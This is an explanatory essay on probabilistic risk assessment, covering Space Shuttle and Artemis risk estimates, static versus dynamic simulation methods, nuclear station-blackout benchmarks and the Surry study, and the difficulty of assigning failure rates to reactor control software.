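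The retrospective study, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), used the latest PRA model to calculate the risk at key earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues give its result for the first flight as 1 in 12, so the published figures differ somewhat. Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents, and barely improved during the first 25 flights. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank in the late 1990s, more debris hit the Shuttle and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after the loss of Columbia in 2003 cut it by about 35%.

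The retrospective figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, compared with one actual loss. Under those figures, the chance of losing at most one Shuttle would have been about 25%, so the record is consistent with them. It isn't independent confirmation, because the modelers already knew how both accidents had happened.

*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, estimates the risk of losing the Shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 85, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. It concludes that this agrees well with the flight record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But the estimate is for the improved Shuttle of 2009, while the flight record averages over three decades of different designs. If the early flights were as dangerous as Hamlin later calculated, the agreement is partly a coincidence.

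### Why the early estimates were too low

Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate known risks from those that NASA had missed or underrated. They started with a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight, then replaced the risks of a solid rocket motor failure and of debris strikes during ascent with the much lower values in later assessments, as if neither accident had happened. This lowered the total to 1 in 42. A thorough PRA in 1981 might have produced a figure of that size, over 2,000 times the managers' estimate. Most of the managers' error therefore came from not adding up risks that engineers could have identified.

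The remaining factor of 3.5 would have been harder to avoid. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the actual risk was about 5 times the known risk by the time of Challenger's last flight. In both accidents, one part of the Shuttle damaged another that had no functional connection with it. Hot gas leaking past a seal in one of Challenger's solid rocket boosters reached the external tank, and foam from Columbia's external tank punctured the edge of the orbiter's wing. A fault tree doesn't reveal such interactions because it follows the connections that designers intended, such as power, fuel and control signals. Tests of single subsystems don't reveal them either.

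Some people knew about problems with the seal before the launch. According to GAO, the joint had a recent history of problems and the booster's manufacturer had at first recommended against launching, but the officials who approved the launch knew neither fact. A PRA would have needed those records to get the probability right.

Other rockets show the same pattern. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about 10 times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, and about 3 times for Atlas. For Delta the two were nearly equal, because its designers had already replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor, Thor. Benjamin and colleagues also fit a curve to these vehicles and the Shuttle, in which the loss probability halves about every 40 flights. That smooth curve does not match Hamlin's steps well, since flying makes a vehicle safer only if engineers notice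 a problem and fix it.

In the 2009 assessment, about 41% of the risk began during ascent, but 53% of it led to the loss of the Shuttle only during the return to Earth. In the days between, a crew could inspect the heat protection, repair it or wait for rescue. These options, together with measures to reduce foam loss, cut the estimated ascent-debris risk from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840.

### One thruster pod, three methods

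*Comparative Analysis of Static and Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Mattenberger, Mathias and Go) analyses one system three ways to test how much such timing matters. The system is a pod of small steering thrusters on a generic crewed spacecraft. The spacecraft takes 24 hours to reach the International Space Station, stays 210 days and returns in 4 hours. The pod has two groups of three thrusters. In each group, thruster A fires until it fails, then B takes over, then C. Losing two thrusters in a group forces the crew to return early (loss of mission), and losing all three kills the crew (loss of crew). If a thruster valve leaks, an isolation valve upstream closes, which also disables a thruster in the other group.

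The static method was a fault tree in SAPHIRE, a standard PRA program. The hybrid was a spreadsheet tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that adds a few formulas for changes over time. The simulation ran in GoldSim, a commercial Monte Carlo program. GoldSim began as software for nuclear waste assessments, including Yucca Mountain's, and later gained a reliability module for space missions, according to Plant Services' *NASA's outer space reliability challenges help out on Earth*.

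| Feature | Fault tree | Hybrid | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next thruster takes over after a failure | No, assumes equal shares of firing | Yes | Yes |
| Mission gets shorter after an abort | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different kinds of failure combine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Isolation valve matters only after a leak | No | No | Yes |

The first row accounts for part of the difference. Let λ be the expected number of independent failures over all the firings one group has to make. If the thrusters work in turn, the chance of two failures is about λ²/2. If each does a third of the work, the chance is about 3 × (λ/3)², or λ²/3, which is a third lower. The published valve data give λ of about 0.021, so the two probabilities are roughly 1 in 4,400 and 1 in 6,600. Common-cause failures matter more, because each failure has about a 5% chance of involving at least one other thruster. Losing two or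 more thrusters to a shared cause is therefore about five times as likely as losing them to independent failures.

Mattenberger and colleagues then reran all three models with the common-cause factors reduced about tenfold. The table shows each static result as a fraction of the simulation result.

| Common-cause factors | Outcome | Fault tree | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Loss of mission | 65% | 67% |
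| Original | Loss of crew | 40% | 74% |
| Reduced | Loss of mission | 88% | 25% |
| Reduced | Loss of crew | 67% | 89% |

The simulation took 11 hours for 100,000 runs. A rough calculation from the same data suggests that the crew would be lost in two or three of every 10,000 missions, so those runs would have contained only 20 to 30 losses, with a sampling error of about 20%. If that estimate is right, chance could explain much of the hybrid's 26% shortfall but not the fault tree's 60% shortfall.

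Because the spacecraft was generic, the comparison did not change a real design. With the original data, the hybrid and the simulation also ranked the main causes of failure in the same order, and a designer using either would have started with valves that fail to open or close. The methods would have led to different decisions on two other questions:

- **Is it worth making the thrusters less vulnerable to shared causes?** The hybrid's estimate for loss of mission falls from 67% of the simulation's to 25%, so the hybrid overstates the improvement by a factor of about 2.7.
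- **Do the isolation valves need strengthening?** They appear as a risk in both static models, which require them to stay leak-tight for the whole mission. They never failed in the simulation. With no failures in 100,000 runs, their contribution is probably below 3 in 100,000.

Mattenberger and colleagues recommend the hybrid for early concepts, when designs change weekly and only relative risks matter. They recommend simulation once engineers have to choose between similar detailed designs. For checking a finished design against a requirement, they think a fault tree may work just as well. The second table shows that the hybrid can misjudge relative risks too, so the first recommendation warrants some caution.

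Simulation can also correct an assumption that is too pessimistic. In *Cabin Environment Physics Risk Model*, Mattenberger and Mathias calculate how long the cabin air stays safe after the life-support system fails. A crew that can return to Earth within that time survives a failure that a simpler model would count as fatal.

### An explosion during launch

Mathias, Go and colleagues, in *Simulation Assisted Risk Assessment Applied to Launch Vehicle Conceptual Design*, simulated aborts for a proposed NASA rocket with a crew capsule on top. If the rocket fails, an abort system pulls the capsule away. Their GoldSim model combines the chance of each failure with the chance that the crew survives it:

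P(loss of crew) = Σ_i Σ_t p_i(t) × k_i(t, w)

Here p_i(t) is the probability that failure i happens in time interval t, w is the warning time before the explosion, and k_i is the probability that the crew dies as a result. For an upper-stage engine that bursts, the sequence is as follows:

1. The burst breaks the structure of the upper stage, and its very cold fuel escapes, mixes with air and explodes.
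2. Sensors may detect the failure before the explosion. The time in between is the warning time, in which the capsule can get away.
3. The blast wave chases the capsule. A fluid-dynamics simulation calculates the pressure when it catches up, and a structural model determines whether the capsule withstands it.
4. Another model follows the pieces of the rocket and calculates the chance that one hits the capsule. Mathias and colleagues count every hit as fatal.
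5. If the capsule survives, it still has to turn the right way, open its parachutes and land where rescuers can reach the crew.

The dangers from an explosion change during the flight. The capsule stays in the debris longer after an explosion at 200 seconds than after one at 100 seconds, mainly because the thinner air slows the fragments less. Near the launch pad, heat from a fireball could damage the parachutes, but this added little risk in the design studied.

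Running the fluid dynamics for every simulated launch would take too long, so the team ran the physical models in advance for a range of conditions and turned the results into curves for GoldSim to look up. They began with pessimistic assumptions and refined a model only if it dominated the risk to the crew.

The simulation showed where earlier detection would help most, but detection can also produce false alarms. Suppose an engine bursts in 1 launch out of 1,000, and the crew survives half the time without warning and nine times in ten with it. A sensor that gives the warning saves 4 crews in 10,000 launches. If it also triggers a needless abort in 1 launch out of 500, and one in ten of those aborts is fatal, the aborts kill 2 crews over the same number of launches. Waiting to confirm the signal reduces false alarms but shortens the warning.

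Mathias and colleagues grouped failures into "bins", each with a typical sequence of events. Mathias and Motiwala (2015) later simulated how damage spreads after an engine failure and found that almost every outcome was unique, often after a chain reaction that was hard to predict. This finding supports simulating the damage, but also suggests that a single typical sequence per bin leaves out many possible outcomes.

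### Guided simulation

Crude Monte Carlo spends most of its runs on uneventful flights. Hu (2005), in *A Guided Simulation Methodology for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Complex Systems*, proposed using engineers' knowledge to steer the runs, and implemented the idea in a program called SIMPRA. Hu's test cases were the controlled tank, a communications satellite and the Shuttle's ascent, with models of its software and of a crew following abort rules. Nejad, Parhizkar and Mosleh (2021), in *Simulation Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SIMPRA)*, describe how it works:

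1. Engineers enter a simple model of the system: its components, the functions each one supports and the ways the system can change state.
2. A module called the planner uses this model to list broad types of scenario that could end badly, such as a loss of thrust followed by a failed abort.
3. A detailed simulation runs until something may or may not fail. A second module, the scheduler, saves the state and considers the possible branches.
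4. The scheduler chooses a branch partly at random, according to its probability, and partly by its value. The value depends on how important the engineers consider the scenario and how much information another run is likely to provide.
5. After a number of runs, the planner uses the results to suggest scenarios that it had missed and remove ones that turned out to be impossible.

SIMPRA can also explore every branch, as a dynamic event tree does. It can then drop branches whose probability falls below a limit, and it records the total probability dropped.

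Hu measures information using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In a standard version of the calculation, if nothing is known about a scenario, the first run provides an expected 0.28 bits of information about its chance of ending in an accident. After ten runs, five of which ended in accidents, the next run provides an expected 0.06 bits. The scheduler therefore moves on from scenarios whose chance of an accident is already well estimated, instead of simulating the same accident thousands of times.

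Nejad and colleagues call SIMPRA much more efficient than biased Monte Carlo, a family of methods that includes importance sampling, because those methods search for a good way to sample without using the structure of the system. The number of runs SIMPRA saves depends on its plan. Suppose one type of scenario occurs in 1 flight out of 1,000, and a tenth of those flights end in an accident, so the risk of an accident from this scenario is 1 in 10,000. Crude Monte Carlo needs about a million runs to estimate that risk to within 10%. If the scheduler starts every run inside the scenario and corrects for its rarity, 900 runs are enough.

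Now suppose a second type of accident, which nobody thought of, is equally likely. If the scheduler also makes 100 unguided runs, there is a 1% chance that any of them produces that accident. The analyst would almost certainly report a risk of 1 in 10,000 with an error of 10%, when the true risk is twice as high. It would take about 30,000 unguided runs, over 30 times the number of guided runs, to have a 95% chance of producing the second accident at least once, and about a million to estimate its probability to within 10%.

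Nejad and colleagues acknowledge that plans may be incomplete or wrong, so they give unplanned scenarios some chance of being simulated. They believe that a large number of guided runs would cover every sequence of interest. The Columbia accident gives reason to doubt this, because the planner works from the functions that components are meant to perform, and the foam that struck the Shuttle's wing had no function involving it. Unguided runs would also have missed the accident unless the simulation included falling foam and the strength of the wing. Guidance is therefore more useful for measuring risks that engineers already suspect than for showing that they have identified every risk.

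### Risk figures for the return to the Moon

Before Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight around the Moon in 2022, NASA put the chance of losing its Orion capsule at 1 in 125. It published no such figure for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew. *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward* (Wattles, 2026) reports that mission manager John Honeycutt said he was not sure what such numbers "mean in reality". The rocket had flown only once, and Honeycutt suggested that the chance of the mission not going as planned was somewhere between 1 in 2, typical of a new rocket's first launch, and 1 in 50.

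A March 2026 report by NASA's inspector general gives two other figures, 1 in 30 for a whole lunar landing mission and 1 in 40 for the part at the Moon. These are thresholds for the first two landings, meaning the risk of losing a crew that NASA is prepared to accept (Spaceflight Now, *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, 2026). *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) presents them as estimates instead. The difference between the two figures leaves about 1 in 120 for launch, the journey and the return. The equivalent threshold for a 210-day commercial flight to the space station is 1 in 200. To check its missions against such limits, NASA combines the assessments of the rocket, capsule and ground systems into one PRA that covers everything from launch preparations to the crew's recovery, with separate models for aborts.

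Honeycutt also doubted that small meteoroids and orbital debris are the largest risk, as NASA's models indicate, because both Shuttle accidents began during launch. The accident record isn't enough to determine which is right. In the 2009 Shuttle assessment, such impacts were the largest single risk, at 1 in 277 per flight, but even if that rate had applied to all 135 flights, there would have been a 61% chance of no loss from this cause.

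Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026. Its heat shield appears to have held up better than the one on Artemis I, according to Outlook India's *NASA Announces Its Artemis III Crew Which Will Test Important Equipment*. Stahl (2026) recounts in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that the Artemis I shield lost chunks of material on re-entry and that engineers took more than a year to explain why. Benjamin and colleagues expect problems of this kind to appear only when a new vehicle flies. One successful crewed flight is weak evidence about the remaining risk, because even a mission with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster usually succeeds.

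Artemis III will now test one or both lunar landers in Earth orbit no earlier than late 2027, and Artemis IV is planned to land on the Moon in 2028. The inspector general found gaps in NASA's analysis of how a crew might survive a serious failure that is not immediately fatal, and noted that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded on the Moon. In October 2026, NASA's safety advisory panel said it would recommend re-examining the landing plan, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

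## Station blackout at a nuclear plant, simulated with full physics codes

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current (AC) power at a nuclear plant, which happens when both the grid connection and the emergency diesel generators fail. The control rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. A few hours later, this heat is about 1% of the reactor's full power, and the electric pumps that normally remove it have no power.

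In a pressurised water reactor, the main defence is a pump driven by steam from the steam generators. It pumps fresh water into them, so heat from the fuel powers the cooling. The crew needs batteries to read the instruments and control the pump, and the batteries last only a few hours. Meanwhile, reactor water leaks out through the seals of the main coolant pumps. If nobody restores AC power in time, the water level falls below the top of the fuel and the core overheats. A static PRA needs a fixed deadline for restoring power, whereas a reactor physics code can calculate a separate deadline for every scenario.

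### The 2026 benchmark

Developers of dynamic methods have simulated many blackouts, but their methods are hard to compare because they used different plants and different lists of failures. In *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study* (July 2026), O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues proposed a common test case for a pressurised water reactor. They listed the random events and gave a sample probability model for each of four kinds of event, but have not yet published results.

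| Kind of event | Example | Probability model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on demand | The steam-driven pump does not start automatically | 0.379% per demand, from US operating data |
| Event spread over time | The batteries run out | Between 2 and 8 hours, most likely at 6 |
| Operator action | The crew starts the pump by hand | A random time for diagnosis, then a chance of omitting the step |
| Failure that depends on the physics | A hot pipe stretches until it bursts | Calculated from the whole history of pressure and temperature |

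One possible scenario, with invented times, includes three of the four kinds:

1. **Hour 0.** A storm cuts off the grid and the diesels fail. The reactor shuts down, and the coolant pump seals begin to leak.
2. **Minute 1.** The steam-driven pump should start but does not.
3. **Minute 7.** The crew works out what is wrong and starts the pump by hand.
4. **Hour 5.** The batteries run out and the pump stops. The water left in the steam generators boils away.
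5. **Hour 9.** The crew repairs a diesel. The steam-driven pump restarts, and the emergency core cooling system, which needs AC power, can inject water into the reactor.

The core is safe as long as the metal cladding around the fuel stays below a set temperature. If the cladding exceeds that temperature, the simulation stops and counts the scenario as a failure.

The crew's diagnosis in step 3 takes a median of 365 seconds, and in about one case in 20 it takes more than 15 minutes. The crew may then forget to start the pump. O'Leary and colleagues multiply a standard probability of error by 2 because the task is moderately complex, by 0.5 because the crew is well trained, and by 2 for high stress, which doubles it overall. The stress factor depends on the simulated water level in the reactor. If the water has fallen close to the top of the fuel, the factor rises to 5, which makes the crew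 five times as likely to forget as the standard probability.

The batteries have run out by hour 5 in 37.5% of scenarios. Battery life has the same range as in the earlier example, but very short lives are less likely. With the same average repair time of one hour, the chance that power returns too late is 1.1% instead of 2.2%, so the shape of the battery-life distribution matters as well as its range.

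For the bursting pipe, the simulation adds up a damage score R. In the standard form of this calculation,

R = ∫ dt / t_r

where t_r is how long the pipe would last if its current stress and temperature stayed constant. An hour in conditions that would burst the pipe in ten hours adds 0.1 to R. O'Leary and colleagues give R at the moment of rupture a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a spread of 0.4. The chance that the pipe has burst is then 4% at R = 0.5, 50% at R = 1 and 96% at R = 2. Their printed formula for R appears to contain an error. It has minus 20 in an exponent where the standard relation has plus 20, and it uses pressure where that relation has a property of the material under stress. As printed, R would stay below 10⁻¹⁵ for a whole day and no pipe would ever burst.

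The benchmark also assumes that the grid and the diesels recover independently, which may make the plant look safer than it is. Slides that O'Leary and colleagues presented at the conference give severe weather as the cause of the blackout, and weather could delay both recoveries. Suppose each has a 10% chance of taking longer than 8 hours. Both would take that long in 1% of cases if they are independent, but in as many as 10% if the same flooded roads delay both repair crews.

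### How a driver program controls a reactor code

The benchmark uses RELAP5-3D, a version of the physics code behind ADS-IDAC. Another code, MELCOR, also covers events after the fuel starts to melt, including hydrogen production and the release of radioactive material. Both codes always produce the same history from the same input, so a second program, the driver, has to supply the random events. To build a dynamic event tree, the driver writes an input file and starts the reactor code. When the simulation triggers a branching rule, the code saves the plant's state in a restart file. The driver then restarts the code from that file for each branch, using an edited copy of the input.

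Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* points out that a branch can then occur only when the simulated plant's state makes it physically possible.

Four drivers are prominent in the nuclear literature. LaChance, Cardoni and colleagues (2012), in *Discrete Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Model Development and Application*, describe ADAPT, from Ohio State University and Sandia, and MCDET, from the German safety organisation GRS. Prescott, Wood and Ziccarelli (2022), in *Dynamic and Classical PRA Coupling using EMRALD and SAPHIRE*, compare the other two, RAVEN and EMRALD, both from Idaho National Laboratory. The battery shows how they differ:

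| Driver | How it handles a battery that may last 2 to 8 hours |
|---|---|
| ADAPT | The analyst chooses a few battery lives and gives each a probability. The tree has one branch for each. |
| MCDET | It draws a random battery life and grows a whole tree for it, branching on events such as a valve that may stick. It then draws another battery life and grows another tree. |
| RAVEN | When sampling, it draws the battery life and every other random quantity before the run starts. It can also grow dynamic event trees. |
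| EMRALD | It draws the time left when the simulated battery starts to drain, then jumps to whichever event comes next. It can draw again if conditions change. |

ADAPT's approach covers the whole range of a variable with few runs, but the result depends on which values the analyst chooses. If the analyst splits the benchmark's battery distribution into three equally likely parts and represents each by its median, the batteries in the three branches last 4.0, 5.5 and 6.6 hours. With one-hour repairs, the calculated chance of failure is 0.8%, a quarter below the correct 1.1%, because the tree contains no battery that lasts less than 4 hours. MCDET avoids this error by sampling, but needs many trees.

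EMRALD spends almost no computing time on periods without events, which suits accidents that last for days. Prescott's *EMRALD, Dynamic PRA for the Traditional Modeler* describes a loop that adds the events possible in the current state to a queue, checks whether any conditions are met, and moves to the next event in time. The output lists the components that had failed when the accident occurred. Unlike a minimal cut set, this list can include a pump whose failure had nothing to do with the accident.

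### The Surry blackout study

LaChance and colleagues connected MELCOR to ADS-IDAC, the crew model described earlier, and simulated a blackout at the Surry plant in Virginia. They assumed that AC power never returned, so every scenario ended in core damage. They studied how soon the damage would start and how much radioactive material would escape.

The team planned 648 scenarios, one for each combination of seven factors. The factors included whether the steam-driven pump started, how fast the pump seals leaked, how long the batteries lasted and how quickly the crew cooled the reactor. Each scenario took one to two days of processor time. The team split the scenarios into six groups of 108, each of which would have taken 16 to 30 weeks.

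Only 145 scenarios finished. MELCOR and the crew model ran as a single program, so a numerical error in MELCOR shut down everything, including the scenarios still waiting to run. A separate bug meant that groups of three scenarios may have been identical, which would leave only about 50 different ones. LaChance and colleagues concluded that two programs exchanging files, as with ADAPT, would have been more robust.

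In the finished runs, the simulated crew kept opening and closing a valve to hold the water in the steam generators at the right level while the batteries lasted. When the batteries died at 3.7 hours, the valve stayed wherever the crew had last set it.

| | Slow cooldown (28 °C per hour) | Fast cooldown (56 °C per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Valve when the batteries died | Open | Closed |
| What the pump did next | Overfilled the steam generators and stopped just before hour 6 | Supplied no more water |
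| Steam generators dry | About hour 14 | About hour 8.5 |
| Fuel damage began | Hour 19.7 | Hour 13.4 |

Overfilling stopped the pump, but the extra water delayed the damage by more than six hours. If the pump never started, damage began by hour 4.

These results do not show that fast cooldown is dangerous. The cooldown rate mattered because it determined whether the valve happened to be open when the battery ran out at 3.7 hours. The branches with the other two battery lives, 5.45 and 6.55 hours, never ran, and with either of those lives the valve might have been open in the fast case and closed in the slow one. The 145 runs were also not a random sample of the 648, because the program worked backwards from the most recent branch and the errors cut off the earlier ones.

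Something similar happened at Fukushima. LaChance and colleagues note that Unit 1 lost battery power while its steam-driven cooling was switched off, and its core was damaged within about 4 to 7 hours. Unit 2 lost battery power while its cooling was running. The cooling continued without operator control, and the core was damaged only after 70 hours.

The 2026 benchmark leaves this effect out because its pump stops when the batteries run out. Neither model includes many plants' procedures for controlling the pump by hand without batteries. Two drivers could therefore agree perfectly on the benchmark and both miss the effect that mattered most at Surry.

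LaChance and colleagues doubted that an experienced PRA analyst would have predicted some of these interactions. But they judged the method impractical as a replacement for static PRA, because preparing the models took months and so did running them. They recommended it for narrow questions, such as which of two hot pipes would burst first.

### A static and a dynamic assessment of the same accident

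In *Dynamic and Classical PRA*, Mandelli, Ma and Smith (2015) compared the two methods for a blackout at a boiling water reactor, where steam-driven pumps inject water directly into the reactor vessel. For the dynamic analysis, they used RAVEN to run RELAP5-3D 20,000 times. For the classical analysis, they simplified an existing event tree from 54 sequences to 18. They wrote a script to match each simulated scenario to one of the 18 sequences.

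In the original static model, the probability of core damage after a blackout is about 2.9%. It comes from the following sources:

| What goes wrong | Probability of core damage | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure pumps work at first, but later cooling and power recovery fail | 1.46% | 50% |
| The seals of the recirculation pumps fail | 1.14% | 39% |
| High-pressure pumps fail and power does not return | 0.30% | 10% |
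| Relief valves stick open | 0.02% | 1% |

Mandelli and colleagues left seal failures, which account for 39% of the static risk, out of the simulation because their model of the leak was unstable. The static model gave no credit for the crew lowering the pressure and pumping in water from the fire system after the high-pressure pumps failed, since it assumed there would be too little time. The simulation could test that assumption. Because the two analyses differ in scope, their totals can't be used to judge which method is more accurate, and only a comparison of matching branches is informative.

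Mandelli and colleagues' main argument for simulation is that it automatically accounts for changes to a plant. If the operator increases a reactor's power, the fuel gives off more heat and every deadline gets shorter. An analyst using a static model has to recalculate the deadlines and then the probabilities that depend on them. Those probabilities can change a lot, since in the static model the chance that the grid is still down falls from 86% after 30 minutes to 2% after 12 hours. But a few extra runs of the reactor code would be enough to update the static deadlines, so the argument is stronger for frequent or complicated changes than for a single one.

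The static calculation can also be wrong. One setting in the PRA program SAPHIRE omits the probability that systems work in the sequences where they do. With that setting, the probabilities of all the sequences after a blackout added up to 1.68 instead of 1, and the probability of one sequence was eight times too high.

When timing does not matter, simulation and fault trees should agree. Prescott, Smith and Sampath (2015), in *Incorporating dynamic 3D simulation into PRA*, report that event-based simulation gives results equivalent to those from fault trees, and sometimes better.

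### Surrogates, boundary searches and clusters

Most analysts can't run a slow code 20,000 times. They can instead fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate model, to the results of a few hundred runs and sample it a million times. This removes nearly all the sampling error but none of the error in the surrogate. Suppose the highest cladding temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 900 °C and a standard deviation of 100 °C, and the cladding fails at 1,200 °C. The probability of failure is 0.13%. If the surrogate's predictions are 20 °C too low, it gives 0.07%, about half the correct value, however many samples the analyst takes.

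Surrogates also tend to smooth over sudden changes. A smooth curve through the two Surry results would predict fuel damage at about 16.5 hours for a medium cooldown rate. The true time could be close to 13.4 or 19.7 hours, depending on where the crew left the valve.

Another way to save runs is to search for the boundary between safe and failed conditions. For a given battery life, there may be a latest time at which restoring power still saves the core. If restoring power at hour 0 is certainly soon enough and at hour 16 certainly too late, the analyst tries hour 8, then hour 4 or 12, and halves the interval each time. Six runs locate the boundary to within 15 minutes, while testing every 15 minutes would take about 60. This works only if there is a single boundary. If safe and failed conditions alternate, as they might when the result depends on a valve that keeps opening and closing, the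 search finds one boundary and misses the others.

Analysts then have to interpret the runs. O'Leary, Das and colleagues, in *A Visualization Technique for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied a sampling method to the heated tank and got about 5,500 scenarios with 82,000 possible branching points. Clustering reduces such a set by grouping scenarios with similar histories and showing one typical history for each group. Siu warns that grouping can hide unlikely scenarios with severe consequences among more likely and milder ones. If 99 scenarios in a group peak at 700 °C and one peaks at 1,300 °C, the average peak is 706 °C and the group looks safe.

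O'Leary, Das and colleagues instead keep every scenario in a tree that the analyst can zoom into, coloured to show how far the tank's level is from normal. The analyst can look for near misses, which matter because a scenario that barely stays safe in an imperfect simulation might fail in a real plant. An option to show only the failures makes the tree easier to read but removes the near misses.

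### Cautions for reviewers

Siu describes several ways a dynamic PRA can give wrong answers without any obvious sign, as a warning to NRC staff who may one day have to review one.

**Inputs outside the valid range.** An analyst who knows little about a quantity gives it a wide distribution. Some sampled values may then fall outside the physical model's valid range and produce meaningless results. Sampling related inputs independently can also produce impossible combinations, for example of friction and heat transfer, which both depend on the properties of the same fluid. Siu advises reviewers to check whether the program detects out-of-range values.

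**Crashed runs.** Some programs stop a run that gets stuck and count it as a failure of the plant. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 runs end in core damage and another 100 crash. Counting the crashes as failures gives a probability of 1.2%, while leaving them out gives 0.2%. Leaving them out can underestimate the risk, because codes often crash in extreme conditions. At Surry, four of the six groups stopped on errors in calculating the temperature of molten debris at the bottom of the reactor vessel. An analyst can report both figures as a range, or restart the crashed runs with smaller time steps.

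**Missing mechanisms.** Besides the worker who stepped on a gas line, Siu mentions a traffic model for planning evacuations that slowed cars down in bad weather but left out accidents and drivers who ignored directions. At one nuclear plant, operators shut down a reactor because they had lost contact with a diver inspecting pipes for the reactor next door, which few modelers would have thought of. The statistical models of common-cause failure in static PRAs have an advantage here, since their data come from events that happened, including ones nobody would have predicted.

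A more detailed model isn't necessarily more accurate, because it has more inputs that may be wrong and its parts may not fit together. In one early study, the simulated crew followed realistic procedures, but the crude plant model didn't behave as those procedures assumed. Siu adds that a video of a simulated flood can make the flood seem more important than a duller scenario, such as a worker forgetting to reset a valve after a test.

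Accidents are too rare to check a finished assessment against, so analysts can test only some of its parts. Experiments provide data for checking reactor codes, operating records provide failure rates, and researchers have used the Halden simulator to test crew models for a few scenarios. None of this tests the overall probability that an analyst calculates from the parts. Comparing programs in a benchmark does not test it either, since the programs can all give the same wrong answer.

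Siu therefore suggests the standard that reviewers already apply to reactor codes, which is to decide from the available evidence whether a code is acceptable for a particular use, not whether it is valid in general. He also wants reviewers to have a tool for asking "what if" questions, possibly a surrogate of the full model. A surrogate could miss the sudden changes that a reviewer most needs to find, so it would be better for exploring than for approval.

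### Slow adoption

In 2019, Siu knew of no current American plant decision that relied on these tools, and thought the biggest obstacle might be the success of static PRA. Plants already have static models, along with trained staff, software and standards. Proponents of a new method have to show that it would add something useful to decisions at an acceptable cost. Many PRA specialists accept that dynamic methods might be better for some problems, but consider them too complicated and doubt the demonstrations published so far.

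Advocates reply that the lack of applications is partly due to a lack of funding. Siu describes a "Catch 22" in which sponsors who want quick results don't fund long-term development, so universities produce small demonstrations, which give sponsors little reason to fund more. He hoped that larger projects funded by the US Department of Energy would break the cycle. The Surry study only partly supports this reply, because the NRC funded it and technical problems still prevented the team from finishing.

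Designers of new reactors have been more willing to use dynamic methods. Siu cites work on French fast reactors in the early 1980s and EDF's more recent use of PyCATSHOO in the early design of the ASTRID reactor. New designs often rely on natural circulation instead of pumps, and there is little operating experience for estimating how often natural circulation would fail.

Prescott and colleagues found in 2022 that industrial use was increasing but still low. They did not expect dynamic PRA to replace static PRA, and looked for ways to connect EMRALD to the static models that plants already have. Taking a probability from a fault tree whenever the simulation needed one did not work. For example, a fault tree might give the chance that a pump fails at any time in a 24-hour mission, including the chance that it never starts. That probability is wrong if the simulation has reached hour 10 with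 the pump running, because the pump has already started and only 14 hours remain.

The only method they judged feasible for now was to multiply the simulation's probability by the static model's. Suppose 1% of simulation runs end in a dangerous state with diesel A failed. The analyst marks diesel A as failed in the static model, which then gives, say, a 2% chance that the remaining safety systems fail too. The combined probability is 0.02%. This method works only in scenarios where the remaining systems don't depend on the timing of the simulated events.

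Basic research on how to compare the field's methods is still under way in 2026. The Department of Energy funded O'Leary and colleagues' benchmark through its university programme. The department also supports work on EMRALD and RAVEN for existing plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Research* still describes the aim of that work as developing and demonstrating the method.

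Siu thought analysts could already apply dynamic PRA to simpler problems, such as deploying the portable pumps and generators that American plants now keep for emergencies like a blackout. Workers have to fetch, connect and start the equipment, with some steps in sequence and others in parallel, and each step takes a random amount of time. Existing simulation tools can model this without a full reactor code, so an analysis would avoid most of the computation and numerical errors that stopped the Surry study.

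## A digital feedwater controller, whose software has no failure rate

The steam generators of a pressurised water reactor need a steady supply of water. Analog circuits originally regulated this supply, but plants have been replacing them with computers, which NRC staff credit with advantages such as self-testing and fault tolerance. This created a problem for PRA, because analysts had failure rates for pumps, valves and relays but none for software.

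### Why software is hard to fit into a PRA

A program does not wear out. Given the same inputs and the same internal state, it does the same thing every time, so a mistake in it stays hidden until a particular input arrives. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* therefore treats reliability as depending on two things: the defects already in the program and a triggering condition that comes from the way people use it. Only the trigger is a matter of chance. The probability that the program fails when it has to act is

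p = Σ Q(x), summed over all inputs x in F

F is the set of inputs that the program handles wrongly, and the operational profile Q gives the probability Q(x) that input x arrives. If the inputs in F make up 1 demand in 10,000 at one plant and 1 in 100 at another, the same program is 100 times as likely to fail at the second plant.

Redundancy also works differently for software. Redundant pumps share only some causes of failure, but two computers that run the same program on the same input share every mistake in it. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996 after both of its navigation computers failed in the same way. The inquiry board under Jacques-Louis Lions found that a program carried over from Ariane 4 had tried to store a number too large for the space reserved for it. The backup computer, running the same program, had failed 72 milliseconds before the main one. The program had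 worked on Ariane 4 because that rocket's flight path never produced such a large number.

NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* covers common-cause failures of this type in digital safety systems. Diversity means having a second, differently built system that can do the same job. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has since developed a way to analyse software common-cause failures when data are scarce, and tried it on a highly redundant system for shutting down a reactor.

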